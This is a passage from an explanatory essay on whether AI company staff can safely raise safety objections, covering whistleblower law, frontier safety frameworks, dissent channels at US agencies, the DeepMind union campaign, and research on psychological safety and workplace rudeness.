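In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or substantial and specific dangers to public safety, and stop companies from using contracts to waive those rights. The bill went to committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. For now, an AI engineer in Texas has to rely on older laws, most of which cover particular subjects such as securities fraud.

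### What companies promise in writing

Companies can also bind themselves through safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies for SaferAI, a French non-profit. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

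One criterion was "speak-up culture", meaning commitments to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 25%. Most of the rest scored 10% or less. These are large differences for a promise that is easy to write down. They also suggest that difficult science isn't the only reason for the low overall scores, because a company needs no new research to promise that it won't punish staff for giving warnings.

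The scores measure whether a company has documented a commitment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess how good the commitments were, and that companies may not act on them. They also looked only at the frameworks, so OpenAI's 25% may understate what it has promised, because it had published a separate policy on raising concerns in October 2024. An employee at G42 isn't necessarily safer than one at OpenAI, and nobody has yet compared the scores with what staff at the 12 companies say about speaking up.

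Companies also keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic published a rewritten one in February 2026, so its 90% applies to an older version. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with their reasons, within 30 days. Promises in these frameworks also have more force than they used to, because employees can report a company for breaking them.

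### How a nuclear regulator handles disagreement

A right not to be punished doesn't oblige anyone to consider the objection. For that, a company needs a dissent channel, a formal procedure for filing a disagreement that someone must answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the country's civilian reactors, has run one for decades under the name Differing Professional Opinions. It works roughly as follows:

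1. The employee first tries to settle the disagreement informally with her supervisor.
2. If that fails, she files a written statement that sets out the agency's position, her own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't adopt it. A programme manager outside her chain of command checks that the matter qualifies.
3. A senior official appoints a small panel of people who took no part in the disputed decision. The employee can propose names for one of the seats.
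4. The panel interviews her and others, studies the technical record and writes a report. The senior official then makes a decision and explains it to her in writing.
5. If she disagrees, she can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations.

The agency publishes a summary of the result, and the employee can ask it to release the full file. This procedure addresses several of the unwritten rules that Detert and Edmondson found in their interviews, because the employee doesn't have to contradict her boss in a meeting and other people help establish whether her data are good enough.

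Michael Peck's case shows the value and limits of a formal channel for dissent. Peck had been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2013 he filed an opinion that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that vital equipment could withstand shaking from nearby faults. A review panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Specialists had examined his argument and answered it in writing, and he was still working for the agency, as an instructor, when the Associated Press made the dispute public. But the process took more than a year, and the plant kept running throughout.

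An AI company would need a much faster version. The engineer's launch is the next morning, and the company would have replaced the model by the time a panel reported in four months. A lab could have two people from another team check a disputed safety test within 48 hours, and hold the release until they finish. That would be a much shorter delay than the week she is afraid to ask for. Without the hold, the company could release the model before the review finished, and the channel would mostly just record who had been right.

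The promise of no retaliation is harder to keep than the timetable. In a study the commission published in 2018 on reprisal and its chilling effect among its own staff, some employees said that raising a differing view had damaged their careers or could do so. The agency had written rules against reprisal, civil-service job protection and a safety mission. An AI company with none of these should expect more fear, at least at first.

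### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for disagreement about foreign policy itself. That makes it a closer model for an employee who opposes a military contract than the nuclear regulator's system, where engineers mostly argue about facts. Diplomats send a message to the department's policy planning staff, who pass it to senior officials and must provide a substantive reply, normally within a couple of months. The rules forbid reprisals against diplomats who use the channel.

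No panel decides whether the dissenter is right, and she cannot appeal. This is because experts can establish whether a pipe will survive an earthquake, but it is up to elected leaders to decide whether to bomb Syria, just as a board decides which customers to serve. The channel can guarantee at most that people with power will read the argument and reply to it.

The history of the State Department's Dissent Channel gives reasons for both hope and caution. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, sent a message signed by 20 American officials protesting their government's silence over mass killings by the Pakistani army. The Nixon administration removed him from his post, and his career never fully recovered. In January 2017 about 1,000 staff signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said that they should "either get with the program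 or they can go". Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, gave employee petitioners much the same reply in 2022. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and it fell the following month.

The channel also lets diplomats sign messages together, which would be useful in companies. An executive can dismiss one unhappy employee as a troublemaker more easily than 23 people who know the subject. But a message with 1,000 signatures is almost certain to leak, and officials may then treat it as a protest instead of advice.

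### The union bid in London

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to get a formal say through a trade union. Their campaign began after February 2025, when Google's parent, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for purposes such as weapons. It grew in spring 2026, when Google signed a Pentagon deal that more than 600 employees opposed in an open letter, Fortune (2026) reported. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind then voted by 98% to ask for recognition. Only union members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think.

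DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily for bargaining "on pay, hours and holiday", as a spokesperson put it (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), but agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. John Chadfield, a union official, later said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED report, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The unions would represent 1,000 to 1,200 people, depending on the account. Separately, Google agreed to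 let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

The organisers mostly want influence over the company's direction. They want Google to withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. They also want employees to have the right to decline particular projects on ethical grounds ("moral refusal") and an independent ethics oversight body, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

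Management argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which technologies the company builds. Its case is strong on the narrow legal point. When a union wins recognition through Britain's compulsory procedure, the employer has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but bargaining over anything else requires the employer's agreement. The right to refuse a project has the best chance of the three demands, because it concerns what an individual has to do at work. Google could grant it and keep every contract, although it would have to find other people for the work.

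The staff also have power because DeepMind can't easily replace them. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about people leaving. Hirschman observed that a credible threat to leave makes managers listen. A union can make that threat for many people at once, so no single researcher has to risk a reputation for being difficult.

### Whether frightened people use a formal channel

Critics of this approach argue that frightened people don't use formal channels. DeepMind's staff already had internal channels for safety concerns, yet those who objected to their contracts spoke anonymously to a newspaper. Anonymity is also hard to keep inside a company. If four people know how the engineer's test works, her manager can probably guess which of them reported it. And a written right does little about the labels and damaged relationships that Milliken and colleagues' interviewees feared, since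 a court can't order coworkers to stay on good terms with someone.

Suppose a new law let the engineer recover the $30,000 cost of a bad reputation in one case out of five, since it is hard to prove why a bonus shrank. Her expected loss would fall only from $2,250 to $1,650, so she would still have a reason to stay quiet. For the former researcher with $2 million at stake, a law or contract that makes cancellation impossible removes the entire $100,000 expected loss. Enforceable rights protect people much better against large losses that leave a paper trail than against everyday ones.

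Advocates can reply that formal rules do more than compensate the people who invoke them. Some people stay silent because they expect nothing to change, and monthly updates or a written decision from a panel give them a reason to speak up. A manager who knows that the board will see a complaint may also answer it properly the first time, so the channel can work even when nobody uses it.

The number of reports a channel receives is hard to interpret. If the Attorney General's first summary shows three reports from the whole industry, the companies may have had few serious problems, or managers may have dealt with them, or employees may have been too scared to write. Edmondson had the same problem when the best hospital units recorded the most errors. Companies could make their own figures more informative by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they had held back a concern that the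 channel was meant for. They could also publish what happened to past reports and, with permission, to the people who made them.

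## Whether psychological safety produces dissent and better work

Advocates of psychological safety claim that people who feel safe speak up more, and that teams whose members speak up do better work. Edmondson's evidence came from 51 teams at one furniture maker. Many researchers have since measured the same things elsewhere, and a meta-analysis combines their results.

If one study of 100 people finds a correlation of .40 between feeling safe and speaking up, and another study of 300 people finds .20, the average weighted by the number of people is .25. The analyst then corrects for imprecise questionnaires, because random error in people's answers makes any real link look weaker. She divides the average by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities (scores from 0 to 1 for how consistently they measure something). If both reliabilities are .87, a raw correlation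 of .27 becomes a corrected correlation, or ρ, of .31.

Pooling studies reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. If nearly every study asks the same people about psychological safety and the outcome on the same day, the meta-analysis will produce a precise average with the same bias.

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 samples covering over 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. They also looked for work that journals hadn't published, and a third of their 117 studies were dissertations, conference papers or working papers. The table shows their main results for the outcomes relevant here.

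| Outcome | Level | Samples | Corrected correlation with psychological safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | Individuals | 15 | .62 |
| Information sharing | Individuals | 19 | .52 |
| Task performance | Individuals | 18 | .43 |
| Voice | Individuals | 8 | .31 |
| Creativity | Individuals | 10 | .13 |
| Learning behaviour | Groups | 21 | .52 |
| Task performance | Groups | 33 | .29 |

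All of these correlations are positive. The strongest are with learning and information sharing, which Edmondson thought linked feeling safe to doing good work. The correlation with creativity is weak, which weakens the case consultants make for psychological safety as a route to innovation.

### Who measured the performance

The .43 for task performance depends heavily on how researchers measured performance. The corrected correlation was .40 when they used somebody's opinion, such as a supervisor's rating, and .07 when they used an objective measure, such as marks on a course. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, which is 16% in the first case and about 0.5% in the second.

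Supervisors may give high ratings to people who seem at ease or whom they get on with, and those people may also feel safe. That would make the link between safety and performance look stronger than it is. But objective measures can also miss what safety improves. A student's mark, for example, may depend very little on whether she can admit a mistake to her classmates. Frazier and colleagues can't say how much each explanation contributes, and they urged researchers to use more objective measures.

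Results also differ greatly between published and unpublished studies. For individual task performance, the corrected correlation was .54 in published studies and .19 in unpublished ones. Journals prefer clear results, and researchers may not submit disappointing ones. Some unpublished studies may also have been less careful, which would tend to weaken their correlations, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

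The link between psychological safety and performance also varies by country. The corrected correlation was .78 in four samples from countries where people tend to dislike uncertainty, such as Germany, Japan and Spain, and .29 in 13 samples from countries where people are more comfortable with it, such as the United States. An American AI company should therefore expect a correlation closer to .29 than to the overall average of .43.

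The results for groups are a better test of Edmondson's claim, which was about teams, and they are more robust. Neither the type of performance measure nor publication made a statistically significant difference, although published studies tended to report stronger links (p = .09). The average uncorrected correlation was .24, so safety accounted for about 6% of the variation in group performance. It accounted for 22% in Edmondson's 1999 study, but famous early studies often find larger effects than later ones.

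Only 13% of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected used different sources for the two measures, such as an employee's report of her own sense of safety and her manager's rating of her work. Correlations were 27% higher when the same people answered both sets of questions at the same time than when both the source and the date differed. The correlations were still moderate when both differed, so people's tendency to give similar answers to every question doesn't fully explain them.

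### What a correlation of .31 means for a manager

The correlation with voice is lower than the one with learning, but it varied less between studies than the correlation with any other individual outcome in the analysis. Voice also belongs to a wider category, helpful behaviour beyond the job description, for which results did not differ significantly whether one person or two supplied the answers. A manager can therefore trust the .31 for voice more than the .43 for performance.

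Suppose she divides her 200 staff into the 100 who feel safest and the 100 who feel least safe. If speaking up were unrelated to safety, about 50 people in each group would be among the 100 most outspoken. With a correlation of .31, about 60 of the most outspoken would come from the safer group and 40 from the other. She would notice the difference over time, but plenty of people who feel safe would still say little, and many who feel unsafe would speak up anyway.

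The manager may be more interested in what would happen if she made people feel safer. Suppose her staff raise an average of four concerns a year each, with a standard deviation of three. If safety causes the whole correlation of 0.31, moving an employee up one standard deviation in safety, from the middle of the scale to about the 84th percentile, would produce 0.31 × 3, or just under one extra concern a year. A team of ten would raise about nine more, and one of those might prevent a bad launch, so the change could easily be worth the effort. But she would have to improve her team's climate a great deal to get that benefit.

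The true effect is probably smaller, because people may also feel safer after raising a concern that is well received, and outgoing people may both speak up more and feel more at ease. *Psychological safety* (Capezio, Barends and colleagues, 2024), an evidence review for the CIPD, a British professional body for human resources, lists correlations between psychological safety and speaking up or staying silent that range from .19 to .60.

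Frazier and colleagues defined voice as making suggestions for improving how things are done, which matters most for a manager who wants objections. Their count mixes suggestions with warnings, so she can't tell from it whether psychological safety will lead employees to bring her bad news.

### Why people who give warnings get worse ratings

In *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017) found that psychological safety was related to promotive and prohibitive voice to significantly different degrees. This fits Liang and colleagues' survey in China, in which safety mattered more for warnings than for suggestions.

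In the same research, the strongest predictors of speaking up in general were personal initiative, a feeling of responsibility for improving things, engagement with the work, a good relationship with the boss and a positive workplace climate. Psychological safety overlaps with the last two, but the first three depend more on the employee and the job. A company that wants more objections may therefore need to hire people who take initiative and tell them that finding problems is their responsibility, as well as making it safe to report problems.

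The research found that people who proposed more ideas tended to perform better at their jobs, while people who gave more warnings tended to perform worse.

Managers may dislike bad news and mark down the people who bring it. Ethan Burris, a management scholar at the University of Texas, found some evidence for this in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012). In his studies, managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those whose suggestions supported it, and were less willing to back the challengers' ideas. They saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

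Other explanations don't require any unfairness. Warnings take time. If the engineer spends four days searching the training data for leaked questions, she falls four days behind on her own tasks, and a fair rating of her output would be lower even though the search was valuable. People in badly run units also have more to warn about and may find it harder to do good work. And some employees who are struggling may point to problems around them to explain their own results.

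Chamberlin and colleagues' correlation can't show how much of the gap comes from each of these. A good test would compare ratings by managers who heard the warnings with ratings of the same people by managers who didn't, and check whether each warning turned out to be right. If accurate warnings lowered ratings, and only among managers who had heard them, dislike of bad news would be the most likely explanation.

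When employees see that colleagues who give warnings get lower ratings, they have much the same reason to stay quiet whether their manager is biased or only counting finished tasks. A manager can fix the second problem by treating a well-founded warning as part of the work. If the engineer's review records her four days of checking as useful testing, that time no longer lowers her rating.

### When disagreement helps a team

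Evidence is mixed on whether teams gain when their members disagree openly, as advocates assume. Psychologists distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. Meta-analyses in 2003 and 2012 put the correlation between task conflict and team performance at −.23 and −.01. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun) updated the estimate to −.09, drawing on 268 samples covering all kinds of team conflict, which means that teams that argue more about their work do slightly worse on average.

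Yuan and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between task conflict and performance lies between −.48 and .30 in 80% of settings. If the settings follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in roughly 38% of them. The correlation was more negative, averaging −.28, in samples where arguments about the work were closely tied to personal friction. This suggests that a disagreement about a test result often hurts a team because it turns into a disagreement about the person who designed the test.

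Psychological safety may affect whether disagreement improves a team's work. *Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams* (Bradley, Postlethwaite and colleagues, 2012) followed 117 teams of five students who worked together for a semester. The students reported halfway through how much they disagreed about the work, and the researchers judged each team's performance by its final project. More disagreement went with better projects only in teams with high psychological safety.

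*Reaping the Benefits* has some advantages over the usual survey because it measured conflict before performance, and its outcome was a piece of work instead of the students' opinion of themselves. But the researchers did not assign teams to be safe or unsafe, and students who will part after one semester have less to lose than colleagues who share a manager. *We've got creative differences*, a study of 55 design teams, similarly concluded that to be creative, teams needed both disagreement and a sense that everyone could safely take part.

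These studies support a narrower claim than advocates usually make. Safety may do little for a team that has nothing to argue about, and open argument may hurt a team whose members don't feel safe. A manager who asks for more dissent without changing how people respond to it could therefore make the work worse.

Feeling safe can also make it easier to suggest something dishonest. In a 2011 experiment by Pearsall and Ellis, cited by Frazier and colleagues, teams whose members tended to judge actions by their results were more likely to cheat when they felt psychologically safe. Trust within an engineering team may make it easier to say that a test score looks wrong, and also easier to propose leaving it uncorrected.

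### Whether a team can be too safe

*The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) argues that moderate safety is associated with better performance of people's core duties, but that performance falls when safety is very high. In four of its five studies, performance ratings came from supervisors or formal appraisals. These studies covered 474 employees of 11 knowledge-based companies, 301 nurses at one hospital, 365 employees of biomedical start-ups and 82 work units. The fifth used 800 store-years from a retail chain (a store-year is one store observed for one year), with service scores from undercover shoppers and revenue per hour.

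Their explanation is that employees who feel free to experiment may pay less attention to routine duties. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, uses the example of a nurse who should give medicine in exactly the same way every time. He advises companies to stop pushing managers to maximise psychological safety, since "good enough is good enough". The paper also reports that collective accountability, where colleagues feel answerable to one another for results, can prevent the decline.

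Psych Safety, whose practitioners promote the idea, has disputed the statistics. Its critique of *The Limits of Psychological Safety* makes several specific objections:

- In the three studies that state where the decline begins, it begins at the 97th percentile of safety or higher. In a sample of 474 people, only about 14 are above that point. Between the average and that point, more safety still went with better performance.
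- The paper gives no margin of error for the decline, so a reader can't tell it from chance.
- A standard way to test for a hump-shaped curve is to add the square of safety to the equation. A hump requires a negative coefficient on that squared term, and it was positive for six of the seven outcomes.
- Nobody measured how routine the jobs were, or whether employees were in fact distracted.

The objection about the squared term is the most serious, because the paper's two methods give different shapes for the curve. The critics have a stake in the answer, but they concede that the evidence doesn't rule out a decline. They consider the retail study the strongest of the five, since its outcome data came from outside the shops. In that study, more psychological safety was associated with worse service and productivity in shops where accountability was low.

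*When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?*, a larger study with similar findings, followed 545 New York City public schools over three years, using more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers. Schools where teachers felt safer were less likely to meet their federal performance targets, while schools where they felt more accountable were more likely to. Schools with relatively low safety and relatively high accountability had the best results over time. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they suggested that without accountability a comfortable climate can become one of complaining. None of the schools had very low safety in absolute terms, so the study doesn't show that frightened teachers do better.

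Part of the dispute is about what "safety" means. Cappelli thinks very high safety often means that people expect no serious consequences for poor work, and he doubts that anyone could feel safe after a bad appraisal. Edmondson calls a team with high safety and low standards comfortable, not high-performing. *Can a Team Be Too Safe?*, another article from Psych Safety, argues that critics mistake low standards for high safety. That is a fair reading of Edmondson's theory, but if advocates count only teams with high standards as truly safe, no study could find a team that is too safe. Measuring safety and standards separately, as the schools study did, is more useful.

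Testing an AI model before release is only partly routine. An engineer has to follow the testing procedure exactly, or the results won't be comparable with last month's, but she also has to notice when the procedure itself has gone wrong. Even if Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli are right about routine duties, their studies didn't measure how well people spot problems or adapt to new ones, the abilities that psychological safety is supposed to help most.

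### Software teams

Research on psychological safety in software engineering has grown quickly. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) maps 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026, sorting them by topic without pooling their numbers. The studies mostly linked psychological safety with higher productivity, better software, more innovation and more satisfied teams. But the review also included studies of "human factors" in general, so not all 112 are about psychological safety. The researchers concluded that there is still limited evidence on whether practices for raising safety work and whether the gains last.

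Santana, Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces*, set a stricter rule for including studies and found only 28. They point out that software work exposes people to criticism more often than most office jobs do. A developer submits her code for colleagues to inspect, and their comments may stay on record for years. So it matters whether the general findings hold for software teams. The existing studies can't show this very well, because none of the 28 collected data from more than one source, for example by asking developers about safety and their customers about quality.

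Lenberg and Feldt (2018), in *Psychological Safety and Norm Clarity in Software Engineering Teams*, surveyed 217 people in 38 teams at five organisations. Developers who felt safer rated their team's performance and their own job satisfaction more highly. But how clearly the team understood its own norms predicted both ratings more strongly, by 30% for performance and 71% for satisfaction. A manager who wants a better team might do as well by settling how it makes decisions as by making people feel safer.

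Buvik and Tkalich (2022) surveyed 236 members of 43 Norwegian software teams. Teams with more autonomy felt safer, and safer teams reported reflecting more on their work and performing better. Alami and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people in agile teams (which release software in small, frequent steps) and then surveyed 423 people. Interviewees said that admitting mistakes helped their teams avoid repeating them, and that people who felt safe took the initiative to fix quality problems.

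The interviews make the mechanism believable, but in all three studies the people who reported feeling safe also judged the results. Lenberg and Feldt acknowledged that this can inflate the correlations. Software companies could measure results much better, because they already record bugs, failed releases and repair times. But a team that feels safe may log more bugs, just as the more open hospital units recorded more errors. Failures that customers notice would be a better measure, since a team can't easily keep those to itself.

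### Experiments that try to raise safety

Experiments are the best way to test what psychological safety causes, but Capezio and colleagues found few good ones. Most of the 89 studies in their review were one-time surveys, and only eight reached the upper grades for trustworthiness. Capezio and colleagues described the overall quality as "rather low", yet concluded that there was compelling evidence that safety helps people raise concerns. That conclusion is stronger than the grades support.

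Some of the experiments reported effects that are very large by the standards of psychology. In Kim (2019), treating online participants as unique individuals raised their sense of safety by 1.22 standard deviations. In Ashauer and Macan (2013), leaders who gave their teams the goal of learning a task, instead of reaching a score, raised safety by 0.78 standard deviations. But it is easier to change how strangers feel about a short exercise than how employees feel about a boss they have known for years.

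The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial at Sandoz, then part of the drug company Novartis. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, worked with about 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees in more than 65 countries. In autumn 2021 they assigned the teams at random to three groups:

- Managers in the first group received emails asking them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings for six weeks, and a one-page guide to discussing what mattered to each employee as a person, such as career hopes or work-life balance.
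- Managers in the second group received the same emails with a different guide, which was about removing obstacles to the employee's work.
- Managers in the control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

Managers who received the emails held more one-to-one meetings. Psychological safety rose by 1.82 points in the first group, or 2.2% of the control group's starting level. The gain in the second group was smaller and not statistically significant. The guide about personal needs helped most in teams that initially felt least safe. Employees in that group also felt more supported and were more likely to see their manager as a role model.

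This is good evidence that a manager's behaviour can change how safe a team feels, because the trial randomly assigned which email each manager got. It also gives some support to Andy Grove, who thought one-to-one meetings were the place to raise vague worries, over Jensen Huang, who doesn't hold them. However, the trial didn't test Huang's alternative.

The emails had a small effect. Kim's 1.22 standard deviations would match the 1.82 points at Novartis only if team scores there had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when the average was above 80. If the standard deviation was 10 points, the emails raised safety by 0.18 standard deviations. With a correlation of .31 between safety and voice, and the earlier assumption that concerns per person have a standard deviation of three a year, a team of ten would raise fewer than two extra concerns a year. But the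 emails cost almost nothing and managers were free to ignore them, so a more thorough programme might achieve more.

In the company's other survey, about the organisation as a whole, the treatments didn't make employees feel more able to speak their minds in the wider company, even though they felt safer in their own teams. Castro and colleagues didn't measure how many concerns people raised or whether managers acted on them.

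A 2025 version of *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* narrowed the analysis to over 500 teams with more than 4,300 employees. It reports that teams where people felt safe voicing ideas were also more innovative, performed better and kept their members longer, but those are correlations from before the experiment. The intervention improved how employees rated their team's innovativeness and their leader. It worked especially well for junior leaders and for majority-male teams, which are common in engineering.

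Nobody knows whether such gains last. The trial measured safety only once, soon after six weeks of meetings, and people's sense of safety can change quickly. Frazier and colleagues point out that in Liang's survey, people's safety scores correlated only .27 with their own scores six weeks earlier.

A software company could easily run a better trial by assigning half its teams to a programme like the one at Novartis for a year and counting the written warnings that people raise before each release. An independent reviewer could then check how many of the warnings were correct, and whether the two groups differed in the failures that reached customers. If warnings rose and failures fell, that would be evidence for the programme that a survey can't provide. If only the safety scores rose, it would suggest that people felt safer but did not dissent more.

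## Whether public criticism teaches or silences

Jensen Huang criticises work in front of the whole room so that everybody can learn from one person's mistake. This helps Nvidia only if the onlookers remember the lesson and stay willing to report their own mistakes. Psychologists have studied the harm more than the benefit, mostly in experiments where someone is rude and the researchers then measure how well everyone present performs and how much they help others.

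### Experiments on rudeness

In *Does Rudeness Really Matter?*, Porath and Erez (2007) ran three experiments that randomly assigned management students at American universities to a rude or neutral version of the same scene. In the first, the experimenter turned away an actor who had arrived late. In the rude version, the experimenter also complained that undergraduates at that university were always late and unprofessional. In the second, students who had gone to the wrong room met an actor posing as a professor, who either gave them directions or snapped "Can't you read?" and scolded them for disturbing her. In the third, students only imagined one of these scenes and wrote a story about it.

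Everyone then had ten minutes to solve ten anagrams and five minutes to think of uses for a brick, a common test of creativity. In the first two experiments the experimenter also dropped some pencils or books to see who would help pick them up.

| Source of the rudeness | Students | Anagrams solved (neutral / rude) | Uses for a brick (neutral / rude) | Share who helped (neutral / rude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
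| Experimenter, about the university's students | 98 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 11.8 / 8.5 | 90% / 36% |
| Stranger, to the student directly | 82 | 5.2 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 7.0 | 73% / 24% |
| Imagined incident | 98 | 6.0 / 4.5 | 10.5 / 8.4 | not measured |

The gaps in anagrams solved are between 0.6 and 1.0 standard deviations, a lot for a single remark. *How rudeness takes its toll* (Porath and Erez, 2011), a later article for a general audience, gives the first two drops as 33% and 61%, calculated from the rude group's lower score. Measured from the neutral group's score, the drops were 25% and 38%.

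Porath and Erez found that neither a wish for revenge nor a bad mood explained the students' lower scores. In the last experiment, the students memorised 15 pairs of words at the start. Those who then imagined rudeness recalled 11.0 pairs on average, against 13.1 for the others. Porath and Erez think people keep going over a rude incident in their minds, which leaves less attention for the task.

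Most people at a public rebuke are bystanders, so the experiments in Porath and Erez's 2009 paper, *Overlooked but not untouched*, are closer to Huang's meetings. Students watched an experimenter berate a latecomer, or one participant berate another for filling in a form too slowly. The paper reports that witnesses did 20% worse on the anagrams and thought of nearly 30% fewer uses for the brick, but if Porath and Erez calculated these figures as they did the earlier ones, the true drops were about 17% and 23%. Only 25% of witnesses helped the experimenter afterwards, compared with 51% of those who had seen no rudeness. Witnesses also suggested more violent uses for the brick.

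In the last of these experiments, some students competed with the victim for something scarce. Competition reduced the harm to their anagram scores, but they still thought of fewer uses for the brick and helped less. This may matter at Nvidia, where a former employee described colleagues fighting for Huang's attention. People who see a rival rebuked may be less distracted by it, but seeing this probably doesn't make them more helpful.

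Witnesses may also turn against the critic. In two experiments with 60 and 48 people, Reich and Hershcovis (2015, *Observing workplace incivility*) found that observers tended to punish whoever had been rude. Employees can punish a colleague this way but have few ways to punish a chief executive.

### Rudeness in simulated emergencies

Riskin, Erez and colleagues, in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), tested 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units at four Israeli hospitals on the kind of work they normally do. Each team had one doctor and two nurses. The teams treated a mannequin that simulated a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease, and they believed an American expert was watching by webcam. Thirteen teams heard a recording in which the expert said he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes into the exercise, he added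 that medical staff like those he had seen in Israel "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other 11 teams heard neutral remarks.

Three judges, who didn't know which remarks a team had heard, scored each person from 1 to 5. People in the insulted teams averaged 2.65 for diagnosis and 2.77 for treatment, compared with 3.18 and 3.26 in the other teams. Both gaps are about 0.7 standard deviations. The judges also thought the insulted teams shared less information and were less comfortable asking one another for help. These ratings are the experiment's closest measure of silence. But the same judges gave every score, so a poor general impression of a team could have lowered all of them.

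Riskin and colleagues wrote in their discussion that rudeness explained 52% of the variation in diagnosis and 43% in treatment, but those figures come from a statistical model that also included information-sharing and help-seeking. Rudeness alone explained about 12%, which is still substantial for two remarks from a stranger.

Eric Widera, a physician who writes for the medical blog GeriPal, pointed out that the expert's remarks were judgmental as well as rude. A polite message that Israeli medicine was poor might have done the same harm. If so, a company can't avoid the damage just by teaching its managers to be polite.

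In another simulation, described in *Exposure to incivility hinders clinical performance in a simulated operative crisis* (2019), Katz, Blasius and colleagues put 76 trainee anaesthetists through an operation in which the patient was bleeding internally. The surgeon was either polite or rude to the nurses, but never rude to the trainees, according to *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice*, a review of research on incivility in healthcare. Of the trainees who worked with the polite surgeon, 91% passed the researchers' assessment of their work, compared with 64% of those with the rude one. Many of those who failed had not recognised the bleeding.

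Few experiments measure whether people speak up. In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 55 medical students to a senior surgeon who either encouraged them to raise concerns or discouraged them from doing so. The surgeon later made a planned mistake during a simulated operation, and 82% of the encouraged students objected, compared with 30% of the discouraged ones. Because the study had no neutral condition, it can't show how much of the gap came from the encouragement. But the gap is 52 percentage points, and in the earlier made-up example of 30 Nvidia employees, a fall of one percentage point in reporting was enough to cancel the value of a public lesson.

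### Which results hold up

A separate team led by Gadi Gilam, a neuroscientist then at Stanford, repeated part of the work on bystanders. In *The Decline in Task Performance After Witnessing Rudeness*, Gilam, Horing and colleagues (2020) showed 112 people online either a real video of a man cursing a nurse in a waiting room or a television scene of neighbours politely introducing themselves. Those who saw the rude video solved 5.05 anagrams on average, against 6.15 for the others, a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations. The two groups did about equally well on the brick task, but among those who saw the rude video, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy did worse on it. Rudeness may therefore silence some onlookers much more than others.

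Other results are mixed. A trial by Johnson and colleagues with 58 nurses, summarised in *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, found no significant difference in overall resuscitation or teamwork scores after a rude encounter. But 66% of the teams treated rudely made a major error, compared with none of the others. Each team had two to four nurses, so there were few teams, and chance could account for much of that gap. *Rudeness and Team Performance* (Gale, Erez and colleagues, 2024) reports from five studies that rudeness makes people less concerned for their teammates, so they share less information and the team does worse. Several of the researchers on that paper also worked on the Israeli simulation, so its results are not an independent check on that study.

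The largest of these experiments, Goldman's *Rethinking Rudeness* (2025), found no effect on memory. Goldman asked 411 working adults to imagine receiving either a rude or a neutral email at work, then gave them a memory test. The rude email made people much angrier, but the two groups' scores were almost identical, at 29.3 and 29.7. Goldman suggests that people may have had no reason to dwell on a message from an imaginary sender, and that some may even have tried harder. But the students in the last of Porath and Erez's 2007 experiments also only imagined the rudeness, and their scores fell. The effect of a mild remark is probably smaller and less reliable than the first experiments suggested. The evidence that rudeness harms teams in a crisis is stronger, though most of it comes from simulations in hospitals.

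### Criticism of the work itself

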